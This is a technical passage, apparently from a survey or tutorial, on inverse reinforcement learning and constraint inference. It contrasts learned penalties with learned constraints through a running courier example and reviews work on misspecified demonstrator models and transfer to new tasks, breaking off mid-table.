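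CoCoRL always stayed within the limits, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy inside the hull. The car then used a default policy of standing still before the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. The IRL policies earned reasonable rewards and mostly avoided crashes, but they broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars when doing so increased the reward.

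In one version, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and CoCoRL still learned to drive straight on safely. This result depends on the choice of features, which limits how far it answers Kim and colleagues' objection. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from the four kinds of bad event and left out the direction of travel. Had they included it, driving straight on would have been outside the hull, because no demonstrator did it. The method therefore relied on the designers' knowledge that driving straight on is acceptable.

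All the demonstrations in these tests came from algorithms optimising a reward within the limits. The tests therefore show that CoCoRL can do well with good demonstrators. They didn't measure how much reward it loses when demonstrators are safe but careless, a case where the theory guarantees little beyond safety.

### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what each method needs to know about the reward, what it assumes about the demonstrator, and what its authors prove.

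| Method | Is the reward known? | Must the demonstrator be optimal? | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Yes, for each task | Yes, to within a known factor | Cells proved unsafe really are unsafe, if the grid is suitable |
| Scobee and Sastry | Yes, or learned beforehand by IRL | Boltzmann-rational | The bans remove at least 63% as much probability as the best list of the same length |
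| Anwar and colleagues | Yes | Boltzmann-rational | Nothing about whether the learned constraint is correct |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, for each task | Only for recovering the true constraint | About as safe as the demonstrator, with at least as much reward |
| Lindner and colleagues | No | Only for zero regret or for proving a policy unsafe | Every policy in the hull is safe, if costs are linear in the features |

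## Whether a constraint is only a large penalty

Methods for learning constraints seem unnecessary if a reward function can do the same job. Rewards can include penalties, and a courier who loses 50 points for every lawn crossing will stay off the grass as reliably as one who obeys a sign. On this view, IRL already covers constraints, because a constraint is just a penalty too large to be worth incurring. A penalty may even describe people better than a ban does. Most couriers would cross a lawn to help someone who had collapsed, and a finite penalty allows for that.

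The objection that a constraint is only a large penalty is correct for a single task with a hard constraint, provided the penalty is large enough. It is harder to defend when a limit only has to hold on average, or when the machine moves to a task with a different reward.

### What happens as the penalty grows

The table shows how a Boltzmann-rational courier (α = 1) behaves under increasing lawn penalties *w* and under a ban.

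| Lawn penalty *w* | Probability of the route of length 6 | Probability of crossing the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.02% |
| Ban | 0.71 | 0 |

A penalty of 10 is hard to distinguish from a ban. After 300 mornings without a crossing, the likelihood ratio of a ban to a penalty of *w* = 5 is about 31,000 to 1, but for *w* = 10 it is only 1.07 to 1. Every finite penalty fits the record worse than a ban, though the difference approaches zero as the penalty grows.

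This is why *w* rises without limit under Ziebart and colleagues' method. Any finite penalty an observer reports comes from a prior or from a regulariser, a term that discourages large values during fitting. If the observer's prior for *w* is proportional to exp(−*w*/10), the most probable penalty is 5.0 after three mornings and 9.7 after 300. With a prior proportional to exp(−*w*), it is 2.3 after three mornings. The courier is the same in all these cases, so the estimate depends more on the prior and the number of mornings than on how much the courier minds the grass.

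### From a budget to a penalty

A standard technique turns a limit into a penalty. Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected cost and δ the budget. Instead of maximising R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ δ, we can solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [R(π) − λ(C(π) − δ)].

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. It rises if the best policy at its current value exceeds the budget, and falls, possibly to 0, if that policy stays well within the budget. Once λ has settled, λδ is a constant, so the agent maximises reward minus a penalty of λ per unit of cost.

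Suppose the courier may cross the lawn one morning in ten, and crossing saves 2 units of distance. A courier who maximises perfectly will cross every morning if the penalty for crossing is below 2 and never if it is above 2. At exactly 2, the lawn route ties with the route of length 6, so crossing one morning in ten and crossing every morning are both optimal.

A Boltzmann-rational courier doesn't have this problem, because a penalty of about 3.85 makes it cross on exactly one morning in ten. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent's objective includes a strictly convex regulariser, such as a bonus for entropy, then under a mild condition on the limits the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the right penalty. Without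 the regulariser, every solution of the constrained problem still solves the penalised problem, but the penalised problem may have other solutions that break the limit.

The right penalty for crossing depends on everything else in the reward. Suppose roadworks add 3 units to each of the routes that avoid the grass, so that crossing now saves 5. The right penalty rises from 2 to 5 for the perfect maximiser and from 3.85 to 6.85 for the Boltzmann-rational courier. A machine that keeps the old penalty of 3.85 will cross the lawn on 69 per cent of mornings, although the limit is still 10 per cent. The right penalty also changes if the courier is in more of a hurry. For the perfect maximiser, doubling the penalty for each unit of distance doubles the right penalty for crossing.

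A hard constraint leaves more room in choosing the penalty, since any penalty larger than the gain from crossing will enforce it. But the designer has to know how large that gain can get. For example, a penalty of 50 fails if going around is 60 units longer than crossing.

### Where no penalty is enough

Lindner and colleagues prove two results against treating constraints as penalties. The first uses the fact that some constrained tasks have only randomised optimal policies, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic one.

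The proof needs only two actions. Suppose a courier can reach a door by North Street or South Street, which are equally long, and the rules allow each street on at most half of mornings. The only policy that satisfies both limits is to use each street with probability 1/2.

An observer who doesn't know about the limits applies IRL. If the inferred reward gave North Street 1 and South Street 0.9, always taking North Street would earn 1, while tossing a coin would earn 0.95. The courier's behaviour wouldn't be optimal, so IRL can't return this reward. It can only return rewards that score both streets equally. Under all of these, always taking North Street is also optimal, and a machine that does so uses the street every morning, although the limit is 50 per cent of mornings.

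This result shows only that the learned reward permits an unsafe policy. A machine that also gets a bonus for entropy would toss the coin, because that is the single best policy when scores are equal. The example also depends on limits that hold on average. If the rules banned North Street entirely, a large penalty would keep the machine off it.

The second result is that a penalty shared between tasks can fail to explain behavior even when the rewards are known. On ordinary days each street is worth 1 to the courier. On other days the courier has a letter to post on South Street, so South Street is worth 1 and North Street 0. The limits are the same, so the courier tosses a coin on both kinds of day. A shared penalty can explain this only if it makes the streets tie on both kinds of day. On ordinary days that requires equal penalties, which leave South Street ahead by 1 on letter days. An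 extra penalty of 1 on South Street would make the streets tie on letter days, but it would put North Street ahead by 1 on ordinary days.

An entropy bonus doesn't solve the problem here, because the machine would still choose between two options with equal probability only if they were equally good. The observer could explain both kinds of day by using a separate penalty for each, but would then have no single penalty to apply to a third task.

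Lindner and colleagues saw something similar in their driving simulator. When they learned a penalty from left and right turns and used it for driving straight ahead, the car broke the limits substantially more often than on the original tasks. They think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

### Learning the penalty without a separate price

Many methods for learning constraints run three nested searches, for the constraint, the multiplier and the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the search for the multiplier is often unnecessary. A penalty of 1 per lawn crossing with a multiplier of 3.85 has the same effect as a penalty of 3.85 with a multiplier of 1, so a machine can learn the product directly.

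Their theorem requires the set of candidate costs to be a convex cone, which here means that multiplying any candidate by a positive number gives another candidate. The search with a separate multiplier and the search without one then reach the same optimal value. If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, any solution to a suitable IRL problem solves the constraint problem. In that IRL problem, the machine is given the task reward and learns only what to subtract from it, unlike in the problem Ng and Russell posed.

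The convex cone condition rules out a network like the one Anwar and colleagues used, whose scores must lie between 0 and 1. A convex cone is also unbounded, which violates one of the conditions behind Kim and colleagues' guarantees. Hugessen and colleagues accept the violation because large neural networks often don't meet those conditions anyway.

They tested the idea on five simulated robots, most of which had to keep out of part of the track, and compared it mainly with an existing implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method. They ran each method five times per robot and recorded how much reward the robot earned before its first violation and how many episodes contained a violation.

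The simplest version of IRL generally earned more reward than the older method, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. An improved version replaced a hard cap on the learned cost with a penalty for assigning costs to the demonstrator's steps. It also estimated future rewards and future costs separately, and periodically reset part of the network. This version earned significantly more reward than the older method on all four summary statistics for reward, and had significantly fewer violations on three of the four for safety.

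Hugessen and colleagues also tested one of the robots with demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories broke the constraint. Both methods kept violations close to zero. The improved IRL earned more reward in each case, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent.

These results are good evidence that the extra search isn't needed for training, but weaker evidence that IRL is better. The two methods trained policies with different algorithms, and when Hugessen and colleagues tried to run the older method with their own algorithm, it did poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that IRL can compete with the more complicated methods, but they don't claim that it always does better.

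They also do not claim that the learned penalty will be the right size for another task. The penalty is a constant multiple of the cost that the older methods learn, so they advise treating it as a cost in a new constrained problem and finding a new multiplier.

For the courier who crosses one morning in ten, the learned cost is 3.85 per crossing, or an average of 0.385 per morning, which a designer can use as the budget. After the roadworks, the new search gives a multiplier of about 1.78, which raises the effective penalty to 6.85, and the machine again crosses one morning in ten.

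This deals with the problem of the penalty's size, but only by turning the penalty back into a constraint. It also needs a budget, and the courier's average is the right budget only if the courier used the whole allowance. If the rules allowed a crossing every fifth morning and the courier crossed less often, the machine will end up with a stricter limit than the real one.

### Fixed corrections and learned constraints

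*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. One learner infers a correction to the known reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. The other infers a cost function for a constrained problem. Both learners can query any state and action to find out where the action leads and what the demonstrator would do there.

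Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for the cost function than for the correction by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², leaving aside other differences between the formulas. When the discount factor γ is 0.9, that factor is 100. Both bounds are upper limits on what a particular sampling strategy needs, so they don't prove that learning a cost function always takes more data.

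Inferring a cost function takes more work than inferring a correction because the learner has to consider actions the demonstrator never took. It must estimate which of them would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's own choice, since only those must have been forbidden. A learner inferring a correction can skip this step because it only has to make the demonstrated action the best option.

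That saving causes problems when the reward changes. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, an unsafe path is worth 2 and a safe one is worth 1, and the demonstrator takes the safe path. A correction of −1.5 explains this choice because it reduces the unsafe path's value to 0.5. In a new environment, the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. With the same correction, the unsafe path scores 1, so the machine takes it, whereas a learned ban would still rule it out.

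In another example from Yue and colleagues, the goal is worth 10, and a correction of −3 on an unsafe square is enough to send the agent round it. Where the routes separate, the safe direction scores 2.40 and the unsafe one 1.90. Doubling the value of the goal raises the safe direction's score to 4.80 and the unsafe one's to 6.80, so the agent takes the unsafe direction. The new version also makes some moves less reliable, but the higher reward is enough by itself to change the route.

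Under hard constraints, an accurately learned cost function provably keeps the machine away from any action that was tempting but forbidden in the old environment and remains both in the new one. The size of the cost doesn't matter, because any positive cost exceeds a budget of zero.

Their experiments used four 7-by-7 grids. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new versions, where actions also had unintended results twice as often. The correction was quicker to learn than the cost functions, but it led to unsafe policies in the new versions. With the learned cost functions, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the demonstrator's. The experiments also included a simulated robot task, whose new version had noisier observations and 10 per cent higher rewards. The correction again failed to prevent violations, and the learned cost function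 did better.

The difference between a constraint and a penalty is smaller when the constraint is soft. In one grid with a small budget, Yue and colleagues changed only the value of the goal. The correction was safe up to a value of 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6, while the learned cost function was safe at every value they tried, up to 2. But learned costs can also be the wrong size. Suppose the true cost of crossing a square is 1 and the budget is 0.8, so crossing is forbidden. An inferred cost of 0.85 also exceeds the budget, so it explains the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. If the environment then changes so that an attempt to cross succeeds only 90 per cent of the time, the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still over the budget. The expected cost based on the inferred value is 0.765, which is under the budget, so the machine will cross. The theory for soft constraints also assumes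 that the demonstrator never randomises, so it doesn't cover the courier on North and South Street.

Yue and colleagues disagree with Hugessen and colleagues less than it seems. When Yue and colleagues analyze transfer, they add the correction to the new reward at its old size, whereas Hugessen and colleagues recommend finding a new multiplier. Both positions are consistent with learning a penalty in one task and enforcing it as a constraint in the next. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would compare a rescaled penalty with a cost function learned by the longer method.

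### When the limits are known and the reward isn't

A designer may know the rules and want to learn what the demonstrator values within them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show the drawbacks of using ordinary IRL for this and letting the learned reward account for the rules as well.

In their example, an agent with an entropy bonus chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. It would pick the better action 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps this at 75 per cent. An observer who ignores the rule wrongly infers that the better action is worth only 1.1 more than the other. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because the agent would behave the same way whether the difference were 2 or 20.

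More generally, they prove that each limit the demonstrator has fully used up enlarges the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, beyond the ambiguity from potential shaping. For agents with an entropy bonus, the learned reward is guaranteed to work under every budget and every slightly different set of transition probabilities only if the demonstrations identify the true reward up to an added constant. Demonstrations never identify the reward this precisely when any reward is a candidate and there is more than one state.

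Restricting the candidate rewards can solve this. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition under which only the true reward fits, and a designer can check it in advance. The condition is that no combination of the reward's features can reproduce potential shaping or the costs behind the limits. It fails if lawn crossings are both a feature of the reward and the cost that the rule limits.

Suppose, for example, the observer knows that the courier who crosses the grass one morning in ten is crossing exactly as often as the rule allows. The total penalty of 3.85 is then the courier's own dislike of grass plus the penalty the rule adds, and the observer can't tell how much comes from each. If someone abolished the rule, a courier whose dislike of grass accounted for all 3.85 would still cross on 10 per cent of mornings, but one who didn't mind grass at all would cross on 84 per cent.

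## Demonstrators who are biased, limited, careless or teaching

Suppose the courier takes the route of length 6 for 300 mornings and never crosses the lawn. Five different explanations fit this record. A rule may forbid crossing the lawn. The courier may dislike mud, or push a cart that sinks into the grass. A hedge may hide the gap that leads onto the lawn, or the courier may have picked a route on the first morning and never reconsidered it.

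An observer who uses IRL with distance and lawn crossings as features will conclude that the courier dislikes crossing the lawn at least as much as walking 2 extra units of distance. An observer who infers constraints and assumes that the courier wants a short walk will conclude that the lawn is off limits.

| Why the courier avoids the lawn | "The courier minds crossing" | "The lawn is off limits" | What would get the courier to cross |
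|---|---|---|---|
| A rule | Wrong | Right | Abolishing the rule |
| Dislike of mud | Right in wet weather | Wrong | A dry summer |
| A cart | Wrong | Right for anyone with a cart | Leaving the cart at the depot |
| A hidden gap | Wrong | Wrong | Pointing out the gap |
| Habit | Wrong | Wrong | Perhaps a change of depot |

These mistakes have different consequences. A robot that wrongly treats the lawn as forbidden walks 2 units further than necessary, whereas a robot that mistakes a rule for a dislike will break the rule once the detour is long enough. An observer who concludes only that the route of length 6 is acceptable is right in all five cases but learns nothing about the lawn.

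The last column suggests that the observer should keep watching until something changes. This often helps, but the observer still needs assumptions about how the courier turns wants into actions.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation can't work out what the person wants. Such an observer would already know what the courier would do in a dry summer or without the cart, and would learn nothing more from watching.

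1. Behaviour comes from a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Any pair of planner and reward that produces the observed policy is a candidate.
2. Every possible reward belongs to some candidate pair, because we can always describe a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy.
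3. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't help, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as a candidate can be.
4. For any candidate pair, there is another of about the same simplicity with the opposite reward.
5. The pair that most people would call reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

The second step already makes it risky to act on an inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward.

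The third step measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd pairs.

| Planner | Reward | The courier, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and walks this way regardless |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the courier does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to take these exact steps |
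| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the courier does, 0 for anything else | Hates these steps and always picks what they hate most |

A program that describes a candidate pair of planner and reward needs only a little more code to output the policy, since it can run the planner on the reward. So no candidate pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code, which makes it nearly as simple as possible.

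The fourth step reverses both what the demonstrator wants and how they choose, which leaves their behaviour unchanged. A courier who wants short walks and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants long walks and always chooses badly. If the first account is true, a machine that acted on the second would do the opposite of what the courier wanted. This step also makes the argument less dependent on the fifth, which Armstrong and Mindermann defend with plausible reasons but leave as a conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were one of the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple.

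They justify the fifth step by pointing out that a full account of someone's planner would have to include how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A "reasonable" pair therefore contains information about whoever is judging that isn't in the courier's behaviour.

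One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann reply by considering only languages in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. This seems fair, since an observer who could design a language around the right answer would already know it. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either, because the courier who wants nothing is still as simple to describe. We could also require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that mixtures of them would meet this requirement.

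People's wants may still be knowable. People often agree about what someone else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Such assumptions might draw on how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. We could tell them apart by seeing whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's manner, but only if we knew what each part of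 her reasoning represented.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer has to assume. They trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, then looked for the reward that would make this planner reproduce the demonstrations. They assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. That assumption does not rule out the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

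Shah and colleagues used six types of simulated agent as demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal. Two overvalued immediate rewards, and one of these foresaw its own temptation and planned around it. The other three were a short-sighted agent, an overconfident one and an underconfident one. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward a machine would earn if it planned perfectly with the inferred reward.

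| How the observer treats the demonstrator | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and reward together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

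The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, the version of the method in that row predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. A model can therefore predict someone's actions better than another model does and still be almost useless for finding out what they want.

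Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but the neural network introduced errors of its own. When the demonstrator was optimal, the observer earned 98 per cent of the maximum with an exact planning calculation and about 87 per cent with the network. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. However, when the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, the observer earned only 9 per cent with the exact calculation, so that method is a good choice only for an observer who already has roughly the right model. None of these tests involved people, whose biases may vary more from task to task.

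A bias can even help the observer infer rewards, if the observer knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behavior reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

### Splitting behaviour into a rule and a motive

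Constraint inference divides the explanation differently, into a rule that limits the options and a motive for choosing among them, but it has the same defect. The courier's record fits a ban on the lawn combined with a liking for short walks, but it also fits a rule that allows only the route of length 6, combined with any motive at all. The second pair is the counterpart of the planner that ignores the reward, and Scobee and Sastry's method would return it if every combination of bans were a candidate.

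The reversed motive can explain this case too. A courier who loves long walks but has to obey a limit of 6 units also takes the route of length 6 every morning, and this explanation is no harder to describe than the usual one. In general, we can reverse the motive and require the result to be at least as good, by the original motive, as what the person actually did.

Methods that infer constraints avoid this problem by assuming the motive is known and often by considering only simple bans. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They are often good, since a courier in a hurry is much more common than one who loves walking and has to obey a limit. But the evidence for them comes from outside the record.

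An observer who concludes only that the courier's route is acceptable doesn't need to infer a motive, so there is no motive to reverse. But this observer also makes a normative assumption, that whatever the courier does is acceptable. A consistent record wouldn't confirm that assumption, because a courier who broke a rule every morning would leave one too.

### How far a wrong model distorts the reward

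Observers have to assume some model of the demonstrator, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless. They count an inferred reward as good enough if it is equivalent to the true one, for instance if both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that leave the average reward of each action the same.

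Suppose the observer's model would recover a reward equivalent to the demonstrator's true reward if the model were correct. Using the model when it is wrong is still harmless if the real demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for some equivalent reward.

A careless courier shows how narrow this condition can be. Suppose the courier doesn't mind grass but has a Boltzmann parameter of 0.25, and so crosses the lawn on only 42 per cent of mornings. The observer assumes a parameter of 1. If the observer infers the penalties for distance and grass together, they come out at 0.25 and 0, which makes the whole reward a quarter of its real size but keeps the ranking correct. If the observer instead fixes the distance penalty at 1, it can explain so few crossings only with a lawn penalty of about 1.96, and so mistakes the courier's carelessness for a dislike of grass.

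In that first paper, two rewards are either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish a small error from a large one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between rewards. The measure first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, so the distance is 0 exactly when the rankings agree. Subtracting one reward from the other wouldn't work, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for each short walk are numerically close, but a machine that maximised one would do the opposite of a machine that maximised the other.

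Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model of the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the reward that IRL infers. They object to an earlier analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) because it uses ordinary numerical distance and assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. They add that many of the earlier results require a technical condition, strong log-concavity, and that nobody has shown whether it usually holds.

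Under the Boltzmann model, a small difference in how often demonstrators forget a rule can change what a robot learns to do. Suppose two couriers follow a rule against crossing a lawn, but one forgets it one morning in a thousand and the other one morning in a million. Their behaviour will usually look the same in a year of recordings. Given enough data, however, an observer who assumes a Boltzmann parameter of 1 and no rule would infer a lawn penalty of 8.6 for the first courier and 15.5 for the second. If going round another lawn adds 12 units, a robot that maximises the first reward will cross it, while a robot that maximises the second will go round.

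This matters less if the robot only has to reproduce the couriers' behaviour on the same streets. Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with observers who want to know what the demonstrator prefers.

### Options the demonstrator never had

The courier with the cart and the one who doesn't know about the gap may both be choosing well from the routes they think they have. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study observers who are wrong about which options the demonstrator is choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches the eye. A robot that wrongly thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

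Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing demonstrations on 20-by-20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. The robot assumed a set of options that differed from the person's real set, and they compared its reward with that of a robot given the real set. They ran 24 trials for each class of error. The median loss was 0 in every class, but the average losses differed a lot.

| The robot's mistake | Average loss |
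|---|---|
| Leaves out some real options but includes the best one | 0.04 |
| Adds unavailable options, but the person has the best one | −0.04 |
| Adds some and leaves out others, but both have the best one | −0.001 |
| Adds unavailable options, including the best one | 0.228 |
| Adds the best one and others, and leaves out some real options | 2.059 |

The negative figures mean the robot did slightly better with the wrong set. The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is 0 if such swaps are equally likely and the person would choose the same demonstration from either set.

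The cart and the hidden gap belong in the fourth row because the observer includes a short cut that the courier couldn't use. The errors in the last row can be much worse. Suppose roadworks close every route on the observer's map except the longest, which has length 9, and the courier takes it instead of an unmapped route of length 12. An observer who doesn't know about the roadworks concludes that the courier likes long walks.

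Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options, because this makes the worst class less likely. The advice makes sense given these averages, but it won't help with the cart or the gap, where the observer's set is already too large.

Chou and colleagues' method for inferring constraints can make the same error, because it treats any better trajectory that the demonstrator didn't use as unsafe. An observer who assumes only that the chosen route is acceptable avoids this error.

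### One careless crossing

Suppose crossing the lawn is banned, and the courier crosses it on one morning out of 300. An observer who takes every demonstration as acceptable adds the lawn route to the permissible region, and no later morning can remove it. Scobee and Sastry's method can no longer infer the ban. IRL with a Boltzmann-rational courier responds more gradually. The inferred lawn penalty settles at about 7.35, whereas it would rise without limit if the courier never broke the rule.

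With Lindner and colleagues' convex hull, the damage depends on how the observer groups the walks. If all 300 belong to one courier, the average is 5.993 units of distance and 0.0033 crossings, and a robot that stays within the hull can cross about once in 300 mornings. If the observer treats each walk as a separate demonstrator, the hull includes the point (4, 1), which is a walk of 4 units with one crossing, and a robot looking for the shortest walk will cross every day. Adding more obedient couriers won't prevent this, because the robot searches the hull for the highest reward and breaking the rule shortens the walk.

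Averaging each courier's walks is therefore a partial remedy. Another is to assume a small chance that the courier breaks the rule. Suppose that under a ban the courier still crosses on 1 per cent of mornings, and otherwise chooses among the remaining routes with a Boltzmann parameter of 1. After three mornings on the route of length 6 and one crossing, the likelihood ratio is still 2.8 to 1 in favour of the ban. After ten mornings on that route and one crossing, it is about 900,000 to 1.

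The observer has to choose the 1 per cent, and so has to assume a model of the demonstrator's errors. The count also doesn't show whether the crossing was careless. The courier may have crossed to help someone who had collapsed, in which case the rule has an exception that a robot ought to learn.

Methods that score constraints by comparing many trajectories can also tolerate violations, as Hugessen and colleagues found with one of their robots.

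### Limits that belong to the equipment

Scobee and Sastry use the word "constraint" for both legal and physical limits. Their general model of cars allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 metres per second squared. A particular car stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below 4 metres per second squared because of its engine. The difference between legal and physical limits doesn't matter for predicting how this car will move, but a machine with a better engine should keep to the speed limit and has no reason to accelerate slowly.

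Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, consider demonstrators who are competent but have limited controls. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, while the robot could move along all axes at once. Copying the person's actions would make the robot needlessly slow.

Li and colleagues' method ignores the demonstrator's actions and scores each situation by how soon the demonstrator reached the goal from it. The robot earns reward for moving to situations with higher scores. An earlier version pushed the scores of situations the robot reached on its own towards zero, which discouraged it from trying short cuts. The new method instead finds points on the robot's own path where the network's score is reliable, and fills in the scores between them. Suppose the robot leaves the demonstrated path 10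 steps from the goal and rejoins it 4 steps later, at a point 2 steps from the goal. The method treats the three situations in between as 8, 6 and 4 steps away, so it rewards the robot for taking the short cut.

The method tests whether a score is reliable by running the network several times with parts of it randomly switched off. It accepts the score if the outputs vary no more than they do for the demonstrator's own situations.

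In a small grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, so it went round the edge. The robot could also move diagonally, and only Li and colleagues' method found the diagonal short cut. In a simulated maze where the demonstrator could accelerate only gently, the robot using their method succeeded every time, with accelerations outside the demonstrator's range at every step, while behavioural cloning succeeded on 12 per cent of attempts. When a real robot arm had to pick up and place an object, cloning took 100 seconds and their method took 12. Li and colleagues describe this as ten times faster, but it is about eight times faster by these figures.

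These are large gains, but the method works only for tasks with a clear goal, and it assumes that the demonstrator's limits don't apply to the robot. Chou and colleagues make the opposite assumption. When a demonstrator doesn't take a shortcut, they mark it as unsafe, while Li and colleagues encourage the robot to try it. In our courier example, a robot using Li and colleagues' method would be right to cross the lawn if the courier avoided it because of a cart. If the courier was following a rule, the robot should stay off the lawn, as it would with Chou and colleagues' method.

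The designer has to know which case applies, and this isn't always obvious. Li and colleagues restricted the simulated demonstrators' movements partly to imitate settings where people operate robots slowly for safety. The robot can safely go faster if speed is dangerous only because a person is at the controls, but it should be slow too if the danger comes from moving quickly near people.

### A demonstrator who is trying to teach

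So far the courier has delivered parcels and ignored the observer, but a courier who is training a robot may act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cooperative IRL describes this as a game in which the person and the robot share the person's reward, but only the person knows it. The person's best action then depends partly on what the robot will learn from it.

A demonstrator can teach by choosing a revealing task. Suppose a courier likes short walks and has a Boltzmann parameter of 1. On an ordinary morning, a single walk that avoids the lawn favours a ban by about 6 to 1. If roadworks add 3 units to every route that avoids the lawn, the same choice favours a ban by about 106 to 1. A courier who wants the robot to learn the rule should therefore take it along on the morning with roadworks, which helps even if the robot doesn't assume that the courier is teaching.

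Exaggeration works only if the robot realises that it is being taught. Suppose the courier walks up to the lawn, stops at the edge, turns back and goes round, making the walk 8 units long instead of 6. Someone who knows that this is a lesson will see a clear warning about the lawn. A robot that assumes the courier is just making a delivery has to explain the extra distance some other way, and may decide that the courier is careless or likes being near lawns.

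A teacher can also show that something is forbidden by leaving it out. Suppose the courier promises to show the robot every acceptable route once, and then takes the routes of length 6, 7 and 9. The robot can conclude that the lawn is forbidden, even though it has seen only acceptable behaviour and hasn't assumed that the courier prefers short routes. Without such a promise, acceptable examples usually can't show that a region is too wide.

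But if the robot treats an ordinary courier as this kind of teacher, it will wrongly infer from three mornings on the route of length 6 that every other route is forbidden. Freedman and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Milli and Dragan on robots that are wrong about how far a person is teaching. Designers can often avoid this mistake by telling demonstrators whether to teach or just do the job, and building the robot's model to match.

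## What carries over to new tasks and new environments

Suppose the courier's company opens a second depot, where the walk to the door is 4 units across a lawn and 14 units round it. Crossing now saves 10 units instead of 2. Two robots have learned from the three mornings at the first depot. One inferred a lawn penalty of *w* = 3, so it scores the lawn route at −7 and the way round at −14, and crosses the lawn. The other inferred a ban on lawns and goes round.

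Which robot is right depends on why the courier kept off the first lawn.

| Why the courier avoided the first lawn | Should a robot cross the second one? | Which robot is right |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about all lawns | No | The one with the ban |
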